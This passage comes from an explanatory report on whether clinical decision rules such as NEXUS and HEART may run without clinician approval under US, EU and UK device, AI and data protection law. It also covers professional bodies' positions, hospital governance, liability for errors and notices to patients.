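4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

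Most clinical decision rules easily meet the first two criteria. A potassium result or a radiologist's written report counts as medical information. But the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. One of its examples of a device is software that analyses a day's troponin readings to estimate the size of a heart attack. The FDA describes a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, so a rule that compares two troponin results taken hours apart is hard to classify.

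As the FDA reads it, the third criterion requires software to offer information and options without giving "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Taken strictly, that would exclude most rules, because a rule like NEXUS gives one answer. The FDA's 2022 guidance took roughly this view and treated a risk score for a specific disease as such an output. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version added conditions that Congress had not set.

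The 2026 guidance is more lenient. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and software that recommends one antibiotic for a professional to consider.

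Enforcement discretion gives a developer less security than the exemption does. Software that meets the exemption's four criteria is not a device, and the FDA can regulate it as one only by finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and issuing a final order. Software that gives a single recommendation may still be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements, and the agency can reverse that choice by revising its guidance.

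#### Time-critical decisions

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions able to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the recommendation. It bases this position partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations.

The 29 January correction deleted a mention of time-critical decisions from two pages, to bring them into line with the changes of 6 January. The restriction itself remains under the fourth criterion. Several of the FDA's examples come in pairs that show its effect:

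| FDA intends not to enforce device law | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain from trauma, where the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

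The back pain example is similar to NEXUS, which also concerns possible spinal injuries after trauma. So an advisory NEXUS tool could count as a medical device even if a doctor approves every decision.

### One score in three settings

Suppose a cardiologist sees a patient in clinic a few days after an episode of chest pain. The software shows a HEART score of 3, the points for each of the five components, and the sentence or test result used to score each one. It meets the first two criteria because it takes the ECG finding from a doctor's report and uses a single troponin result. It probably depends on enforcement discretion under the third, since it gives one risk estimate instead of a list of options.

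For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the rule was developed and validated. It also recommends that the output show the professional any missing or unexpected values. Software that recorded unstated findings as absent without telling the professional, as CDR-Agent does, would not follow this advice.

If a doctor in an emergency department sees the same screen when deciding whether to send a patient home, the software is probably a device, even though the code is identical. The FDA's list of devices includes software that uses reported ECG changes and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A developer could reply that HEART predicts events over several weeks and that a stable patient can wait while the doctor checks the inputs. The FDA gives no cut-off in minutes or hours, so this argument could succeed,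 but it would be a risky basis for a product. Researchers designed HEART for emergency departments, so hospitals have the least need for the version most likely to escape device law.

In the last setting, the system reads the record, calculates the score, and discharges the patient or orders more tests by itself. It fails the third criterion because no professional receives a recommendation, and the fourth because nobody reviews its basis. Enforcement discretion doesn't apply, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. Greater accuracy or a clearer explanation wouldn't make the system exempt, since the exemption covers only support for a professional who can review the reasoning. The exemption also depends on intended use, which a hospital would change by connecting an exempt calculator to its ordering system.

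Software that counts as a device can still be legal. LumineticsCore, the eye screening system that works without a clinician reading the images, went through De Novo review, the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The more common route, 510(k), requires the developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An unattended HEART system would probably need De Novo review, unless the FDA judged the risk high enough to require premarket approval, which is stricter.

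The FDA has cleared at least one product that uses an LLM. UpDoc received 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a narrow function that clinicians supervise, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The LLM handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the result. This resembles the design in which an LLM extracts findings and ordinary code applies the rule, but the clearance is not a precedent for removing the clinician, because clinicians supervise UpDoc.

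### Devices that reach patients before authorisation

In January 2026, the FDA began taking statements of interest from companies for a pilot called TEMPO, which allows some devices to reach patients before the agency has authorised them. It announced the first participant in July. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while its device serves patients in ACCESS, a payment programme within Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. These requirements include premarket authorisation and may include the rules on informed consent and ethics review boards. The FDA expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and the others cover musculoskeletal pain and behavioural health.

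Companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses.

TEMPO doesn't provide a route to full automation. It accepts only devices for use with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and it excludes any that could pose a serious risk to patients. A rule for neck injuries that ran without a clinician's supervision would fail both conditions.

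Cadence is the TEMPO participant closest to an automated rule. Its HypertensionOS software proposes starting a blood pressure drug or changing its dose. According to Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), a patient measures their blood pressure at home, the software checks fixed eligibility and safety criteria, and a clinician, typically a nurse practitioner, decides whether to prescribe what the software proposes. TEMPO is open only to devices, so the FDA apparently regards HypertensionOS as one even though a clinician approves each change. Innolitics concludes from this that human approval does not by itself take software outside device law.

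The clinicians who review the proposals work for Cadence, just as the physicians in Utah's prescription pilot work for Doctronic. Innolitics therefore wants to see how often the clinicians override the software and whether anyone audits them independently. In a study of 23,638 patients in Cadence's programme, the share who met their blood pressure target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%. The study had no control group, so some of these patients might have improved without the programme.

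*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that Cadence and another participant, Limbic, use generative AI. Innolitics describes the part of Cadence's system in TEMPO as fixed rules, but Cadence may use generative AI elsewhere in its platform. Limbic's product is clearly generative. *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* (Fierce Healthcare) describes a voice agent that conducts 20-minute therapy sessions by phone, with clinician oversight.

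### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA has no formal guidance specifically for generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) says formal guidance could still be several steps away.

The paper proposes judging risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence are giving information, telling the user what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics gives two of the FDA's examples of software acting alone: prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The second carries more risk because the treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

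By this reasoning, an unattended NEXUS system would rank high on both scales, because it would act alone and a missed neck fracture can paralyse someone. The FDA also proposes to count excessive escalation as a failure, so a triage system couldn't pass by sending every patient to the emergency department.

The most consequential proposal, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from the change and whose founder had lobbied for it, argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. This argument is strongest when errors are discovered quickly. When a rule withholds tests, its errors can stay hidden, so monitoring could miss the most serious failures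 unless the hospital separately followed up the patients the rule had cleared.

The paper also addresses changes that an LLM's developer makes without the device manufacturer's involvement. Such changes might mean the device has to be tested again. The paper does not examine whether the FDA has the legal authority to do all this. It treats fully autonomous action as something to regulate according to risk, and does not suggest a general ban.

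### State permission and federal law on prescribing

A rule that leads to a prescription raises a further problem in American law, because states license clinicians and regulate the practice of medicine, while federal law covers devices and drugs. Utah has used its state powers to allow AI prescribing. Under its agreement with Doctronic, the state will not enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, adds that the state is making exceptions to its rules on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing.

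In a 2026 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen question whether these permissions are enough. One of their two main points, quoted in the Guts and Growth blog post *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, is that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", yet the FDA has reportedly not reviewed it.

The three also consider it unclear whether an AI renewal meets the federal requirement that prescription drugs be prescribed by a "practitioner licensed by law". Dispensing a drug without such a prescription counts as misbranding, an offence with possible civil or criminal penalties. If an AI renewal doesn't meet the requirement, federal law overrides Utah's permission.

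Gerke goes further in the University of Illinois' *Paper*, a press release about the article. She reads the plain meaning of the statute as requiring a human to authorise a refill, so the pilot "might be a violation of the law". A state could respond that Congress left licensing to the states, so a state may decide who or what counts as licensed. This argument is weaker for Utah, because it has only promised not to punish Doctronic's system for acting without a licence, rather than granting it one. The prescribing problem is much smaller while a physician approves every renewal, but it becomes pressing when Utah lets the system send prescriptions before anyone reviews them.

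In practice, much depends on whether the FDA intervenes, and the Associated Press has reported that it doesn't plan to. Gerke and her colleagues anticipated this and warned that inaction could leave patients without assurance that the system is safe. Inaction doesn't make the pilot lawful, and a future administration could take a different view.

The White House has also pressured states through an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with national priorities. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* points out that the order does not repeal states' authority over medical practice. Utah's pilot also fits the administration's preference for innovation, so the order is more likely to threaten states that restrict medical AI.

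The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had authorised it as a device. Gerke still described it as a proposed bill in 2026. Even if Congress passed it, Utah's waiver alone would not satisfy its conditions, because Doctronic would still need FDA authorisation.

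States are taking different approaches. Utah has approved another renewal system, from the psychiatric company Legion. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, the system cannot start drugs, change doses or handle controlled substances, and its patients must be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Illinois passed a law in 2025 prohibiting AI systems from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy.

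The dispute over prescribers doesn't affect every automated rule. A system that runs NEXUS prescribes no drug, so misbranding isn't an issue. It would still need FDA authorisation as a device, and a state could still regard the decision to withhold an X-ray as practising medicine without a licence.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that a professional can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that processes an individual patient's data for a medical purpose is generally a medical device, even if a doctor makes the final decision. Under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle in 2017 to software that checks prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses.

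Rule 11 of the Regulation determines how strictly the EU controls such software. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its class depends on the harm those decisions could cause:

| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

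For devices in class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

A literal reading of Rule 11 would put NEXUS in class III, since a missed neck injury can kill. Under the EU's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, the class also depends on how much the software's output determines care. Software that only informs a decision can be in class IIa even when the patient's condition is critical, while software that makes the diagnosis or triggers treatment in the same situation is in class III. Removing the clinician could therefore move the same decision rule from class IIa to class III.

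The EU has allowed some software to work alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Like the American eye screening systems, it does one narrow task.

Article 5(5) of the Regulation also lets a health institution make and use its own software without a CE mark if the software meets the safety requirements and the institution documents the design and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its needs. The institution generally can't transfer the software to another institution. This option could suit a hospital that wants to automate a single rule, but the hospital would be responsible for work that a manufacturer and a notified body would otherwise do.

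#### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as the five NEXUS criteria, may not count as AI under the Act, but one that uses an LLM to extract the findings almost certainly does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which implies that some systems will act with considerable independence.

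Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each case. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it does require two people to verify each result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators could therefore have required case-by-case checks in medicine, but they did not. A hospital might satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who monitor an unattended rule and can reverse its decisions or shut it down. But reversing a decision to withhold an X-ray helps only if someone notices the error before the patient is harmed, so an overseer who sees only monthly statistics would probably not be enough for NEXUS.

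These requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. An automated rule that decides which emergency patients doctors see first could therefore face the 2027 deadline.

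The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these requirements would not apply to them directly. The proposal would also put some software in lower device classes.

#### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The strongest European restriction on full automation is in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities list decisions that affect access to health services as an example, so refusing a scan could well count.

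The Article's exceptions are narrower for health data. The hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. The usual legal basis for using health data in treatment is not enough.

Consent would be difficult to rely on for NEXUS. Two of its five findings are intoxication and reduced alertness, and patients with either may be unable to give valid consent. The hospital would need to check that a patient was sober and alert before asking permission for software to make the same checks. It would also need a clinician for everyone who refused. Consent is more practical for planned appointments, such as eye screening or a review of long-term medication.

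A hospital may not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a doctor who approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The case concerned loans, and a court might treat medicine differently, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score without examining it.

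None of these EU laws forbids full automation outright. The device rules and the AI Act set conditions on the product and its oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits full automation by default, but a member state can pass a law that permits a particular use. For emergency care, such a law is probably the only dependable legal basis.

### The United Kingdom

The MHRA, the British regulator, regards decision support software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning, which can be as simple as a calculation. A coded clinical rule would usually qualify, whether or not it uses AI. British law does not require a clinician to approve each output of a device, but the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and works for its stated purpose.

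Great Britain still regulates devices under 2002 rules based on older EU directives. These rules have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11, so many decision support tools are in class I, the lowest, and their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves, without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move many of these tools into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

This leaves a gap for automated rules. A manufacturer could in principle register a class I tool for clinicians to consult, and a hospital could then connect it to its ordering system and let it act alone. The manufacturer's declaration would cover only the advisory use, so the hospital would be using the tool outside its stated purpose, without evidence that this use was safe.

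In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's recommendations are due in 2026 and would not change what a hospital may do until the government or the MHRA acted on them.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations may now make many significant decisions automatically if they inform people and offer human intervention. Decisions based on health data are still more restricted and need explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest. These restrictions apply unless a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and a clinician approving outputs without looking at them would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

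The table summarises what each jurisdiction permits when no clinician approves the individual case.

| Jurisdiction | Allowed without a clinician | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | The specific decision that the FDA has authorised a device to make. AI prescribing is legally doubtful | FDA authorisation through 510(k), De Novo review or premarket approval |
| Utah | Specified prescriptions, once a pilot has passed the phase in which physicians approve every case | An agreement with the state, plus any approval that federal law requires |
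| European Union | The purpose that the device's certificate covers. Significant decisions based on health data also need explicit consent or a specific law | A notified body's certificate for class IIa and above, or compliance with the in-house rules. AI Act duties follow in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Great Britain | The device's stated purpose, with similar limits on decisions based on health data | Device marking and MHRA registration. Class I manufacturers can declare compliance themselves, and higher classes need an outside assessment |

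## Professional bodies, hospital governance and liability

A hospital that is legally allowed to run a rule unattended still has to decide who is responsible for it and who pays if it harms a patient, and it needs its doctors to accept the arrangement. Professional bodies have published positions on AI that acts without a clinician. Few of these positions are binding, but legislators consult them, and a court may use them to judge what a careful hospital would have done.

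### What professional bodies accept

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, took positions in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In June its policy-making House of Delegates adopted principles that treat AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA's announcement. In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a more flexible policy on doctors' future role. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and that doctors should help define which responsibilities they keep and which ones technology can safely support. Even then, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) described the AMA as adamant that humans must remain in the loop.

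On 13 October the AMA went further, releasing a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, a health care provider defines the AI's function, the evidence supporting it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. This amounts to conditional acceptance of autonomous AI, since AI that could never act alone would have no authority to earn. But the framework is voluntary, and Kallur's summary mentions no fixed standard of evidence, so a sceptic could always ask for more.

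AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports that in November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. A hospital could still authorise software for one task without treating it as a doctor. The policy matters more for prescribing than for withholding an X-ray, because American federal law on prescribing refers to a licensed practitioner.

The AMA's proposals for how the FDA should oversee generative AI are also compatible with some autonomy. The AMA calls for risk-based oversight, in line with its older policy that regulation should depend on the risk of harm and the benefit. The FDA is considering an evaluation modelled on how hospitals assess and credential physicians, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital could limit software to one rule, just as it can permit a surgeon to remove gallbladders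 but not to operate on hearts.

Other bodies have taken these positions:

- **Primary care.** The Utah Academy of Family Physicians objected to Doctronic's prescription pilot. In a statement quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), it criticised the lack of guardrails and called human involvement "still necessary to truly guarantee appropriate healthcare". This comes close to rejecting autonomy, at least for prescriptions.
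- **World Health Organization (WHO).** Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, calls for humans to remain in full control of medical decisions. The same guidance lets the degree of oversight vary with risk, as long as it is meaningful and clinicians can override the system. The WHO therefore rejects handing over control, but it doesn't clearly require a clinician to approve every case.
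- **United Kingdom.** The General Medical Council, which registers doctors and sets their professional standards, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. This advice covers assistance only. It gives no answer for a case in which no doctor made a decision.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license doctors, may address that gap. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that in October the federation convened a group to draft recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision. The recommendations won't be binding, but state boards and legislators could adopt them.

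### Whether present care is the right comparison

Supporters of autonomy reply that these bodies compare AI with ideal care, while many patients get late care or none. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, hoped the pilot would show where AI can cut costs and widen access in low-risk tasks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Nolan that a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

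Comparing the AI system with present care is right in principle, because a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. But the 125,000 deaths include people who stopped because of side effects, price or forgetfulness, whom faster renewals wouldn't help. Managed Healthcare Executive cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figure that missed medicines cause more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs, and Pavelle told the magazine that failed renewals are thought to account for about 30% of it. Even if that is right, the system could save at most about $30 billion a year, and only if every one of these patients used it, took a drug on its list and kept taking that drug.

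A system that prepares each renewal for a doctor to approve with one click might remove most of the delay, and so might giving pharmacists more authority. Supporters of full automation have to show that it has a benefit over these options as well as over present care.

The access argument is much weaker for NEXUS. The patient is already in an emergency department, and someone has to examine the neck whether or not software applies the rule. Removing the doctor's approval would save perhaps a minute per patient, not several weeks. A hospital could still argue that quicker decisions shorten queues, but it would need evidence from its own department.

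#### The argument from judgment

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Nolan that even routine care requires "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all". Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, noted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient asking for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician works out whether the drug caused it. This is a good argument against systems that can't recognise such cases, but it is weaker if the system reliably escalates any new symptom, or if the alternative is a doctor who renews prescriptions from a queue without speaking to the patient.

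Whyte also argued that a small error rate can cause real harm at scale, which is true of doctors as well. If doctors wrongly renewed 3 prescriptions in 1,000 and an AI system wrongly renewed 2 in 1,000, then over a million renewals the doctors would make 3,000 errors and the system 2,000. Scale is a particular problem for software when a single fault affects many patients before anyone notices it.

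A JAMA viewpoint published in August makes the boldest opposing claim. It predicts that AI alone is likely to be better at "cognitive medical functions" than physicians working with or without it, as quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The writers also expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while reliance on it erodes doctors' skills. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss. If doctors do lose skill, they will become worse reviewers, which weakens the case for keeping them in every decision. They will also be less able to take over escalated cases, and every workable form of automation depends on their doing so.

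#### Whether self-interest matters

The AMA represents doctors, whose income and standing depend partly on their continuing to make clinical decisions. This interest is a reason to discount claims that rest on the AMA's authority alone, such as the claim that only physicians can validate an AI system's output. A claim that software misses rashes can be judged on the evidence, and doctors are well placed to know what a rushed record leaves out.

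Supporters of automation have interests too. The investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, helped write the JAMA viewpoint. Doctronic wants to expand into new prescriptions, and Utah wants to attract AI companies. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician who considers AI refills low-risk, told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients should ask who the client is when a refill platform also sells to health insurers, because the platform might then aim to cut drug spending.

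It would be fairer to judge each side by whether it names the evidence that would change its mind. The AMA's October framework at least makes authority depend on evidence, which its June policy does not. Supporters of autonomy could do the same by naming an error rate at which they would stop.

### What a hospital has to do before the rule runs

English law sets out the most concrete duties. NHS England maintains two clinical safety standards for health software, with or without AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. A hospital that builds its own system has to meet both. Version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England has been reviewing them, so a hospital should check whether newer versions are in force.

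In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Its seven elements cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation standard, though the Joint Commission planned to add detailed playbooks and a certification programme.

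Neither the English standards nor the American guidance prohibits software from acting alone, but both leave it to the hospital to show that it has controlled the risks.

An unattended rule needs a named person with the authority to switch it off, and a deputy for when that person is away. DCB0160 requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who makes sure the hospital follows the process. Many American hospitals rely on committees. The one at UMass Memorial includes clinicians, lawyers, ethicists, and IT and risk management staff, as Christopher Cheney reported for HealthLeaders. A committee brings in more expertise, but it can't respond immediately to a problem in the middle of the night.

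A hospital that automates NEXUS should approve the whole system, including the rule's published source, the code, the LLM's version, the prompt, the definitions of the findings, the patients it covers, and the action it may take. A change to any of these should require new approval. DCB0160 requires a hospital to repeat its risk assessment when the software changes, which is hard to do if the LLM's supplier updates the model without notice. The contract should therefore either fix the version or require notice of updates. The AMA's toolkit advises health systems to list prohibited uses as well as permitted ones, according to *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. For NEXUS, the hospital could prohibit use in young children and in patients with penetrating injuries.

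**A hazard log.** Both English standards require one. It lists each way the software could harm a patient, the cause, the severity and likelihood, and the control that reduces the risk. For an unattended NEXUS system, part of it might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient gets no X-ray | The note doesn't mention the neck examination | Clear a patient only if all five findings are documented as absent |
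| The rule runs on a patient it excludes | Triage staff enter the wrong type of injury | Check the exclusions again in the clinician's note |
| Performance falls after an update | The supplier changes the LLM | Fix the version, and repeat the tests before any change |
| Nobody decides about a patient | The system fails, and staff assume it is running | Show an alarm, and return to decisions by clinicians |

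The manufacturer and the hospital each use their log to support a written safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Staff need training on which decisions the software makes, how to override it, and what to do when it stops working. People who write notes need training too, even if they never open the software, because once a rule runs unattended, a hurried phrase such as "neck fine" can determine whether a patient has an X-ray.

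**Incident reporting.** When a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries that a device may have caused to the manufacturer within the same period. In England, staff report patient safety events to a national service and problems with devices to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. All of these systems depend on someone suspecting the software. If a patient returns with a missed fracture, the doctor may assume that a colleague decided against an X-ray. The record should therefore state that software made the decision, and which version.

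### Who is liable for one wrong decision

Suppose a woman arrives after a car crash, and a nurse records tenderness along the midline of her neck. The LLM extracts "no tenderness", and the system withholds the X-ray without human approval. She goes home with a fracture that later damages her spinal cord. Courts have decided few, if any, cases like this, so the outcome depends on how they extend existing principles. American law also varies by state.

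The patient could sue the developer for selling a defective product. Some American courts have treated software as a service, to which this kind of claim doesn't apply. Federal law also blocks many claims over devices with premarket approval, though usually not over those cleared through 510(k). But removing the clinician weakens one of the developer's usual defences. The maker of a drug or device can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, but here no doctor stood between the software and the patient. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

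A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but in this case the nurse recorded the finding correctly and no employee made the decision. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it never tested the LLM on its own notes. The hazard log then becomes evidence, which helps the hospital if staff identified and controlled the risk, or the patient if they identified it and did nothing.

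*The supervising physician.* The doctor on duty never saw the decision and may not have been required to check it. A medical director who approved the system or monitors it is more exposed to liability, particularly if they ignored warnings. Ordering software often requires a doctor's name. If the hospital enters the name of whoever is on duty, the record will suggest that this doctor chose not to order the X-ray.

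Under the AMA's October framework, accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. Applied to this patient, it might give these results:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The LLM misread a clear sentence | The developer, and the hospital if it skipped its own tests |
| The developer changed the model without notice | The developer |
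| The hospital changed its note template and didn't repeat the tests | The hospital |
| The medical director ignored reports of similar errors | The medical director and the hospital |
| The system worked as designed, but the rule itself missed the injury | Possibly nobody |

The case in the last row could leave a patient with no compensation. In the original NEXUS study, the criteria missed 8 of 818 injured patients even when clinicians applied them. A lawyer would struggle to argue that software is defective when it reproduces a known and accepted error rate. Patients face the same problem when a careful doctor applies the rule, but they can at least question the doctor. The WHO has raised the possibility of no-fault compensation funds, which would pay injured patients without requiring them to prove who was to blame.

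The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a simpler approach on 9 November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws that make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable, instead of the physician, when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. It also wants to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. Making vendors liable suits full automation, since the doctor has no chance to correct the output, but it doesn't cover a fault caused by the hospital's own note template. The AMA is more obviously self-interested in seeking protection for doctors. If that protection were absolute, a patient might have no claim against a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct warning.

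An older AMA policy asks developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and to carry insurance. The company behind the LumineticsCore eye screening system has said it does so. A hospital can ask for the same terms. If the contract instead limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the hospital may have to pay the rest of the damages, and a spinal cord injury can cost millions of dollars.

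#### Doctronic's terms of service

In Utah's prescription pilot, the developer Doctronic took on a doctor's task without accepting a doctor's liability. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several parts of Doctronic's public terms, including a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a denial that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, and a limit on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The Office argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

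It proposed deleting the malpractice clause without a replacement, removing the statement that AI renewals create no doctor–patient relationship, and lifting the limit for claims about those renewals. It is unclear whether Doctronic has since changed the terms.

The terms are also hard to reconcile with the company's claim to reporters, relayed by Nolan, that a malpractice policy covers the AI and ensures that it meets the same legal standards as a doctor. Liability insurance pays when the insured party is liable, so if the terms succeeded in removing liability, the policy might never pay a patient. A court might well refuse to enforce the terms, because many American states don't let health care providers escape liability for negligence through advance waivers. But the $200 limit may still discourage injured patients who read it from calling a lawyer.

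### What patients should be told

In a poll that KFF describes, more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review. An unattended rule has no such review, so a hospital can't assume that people who accept AI in general would accept this use.

Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, though they have more time to do so in emergencies. In California, if generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a notice of this and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Neither law entitles the patient to have a clinician make the decision. The Joint Commission's guidance advises hospitals to notify patients when AI directly affects their care, and to seek consent where appropriate. The AMA article *Make sure health AI works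 for patients and physicians* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates has called for disclosure to health professionals, which would help the doctor who sees the patient next.

A useful notice for a NEXUS patient would explain that software decided against an X-ray and that no clinician approved the decision. It would also list the five findings the software relied on and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. A sentence in the admission forms saying that the hospital "uses AI" would give the patient almost no information. A patient who sees the findings could reply "but my neck does hurt there", which could expose an extraction error before they leave. The notice won't protect patients who are drunk, confused or unable to read it, so the system needs its own safeguards for them.

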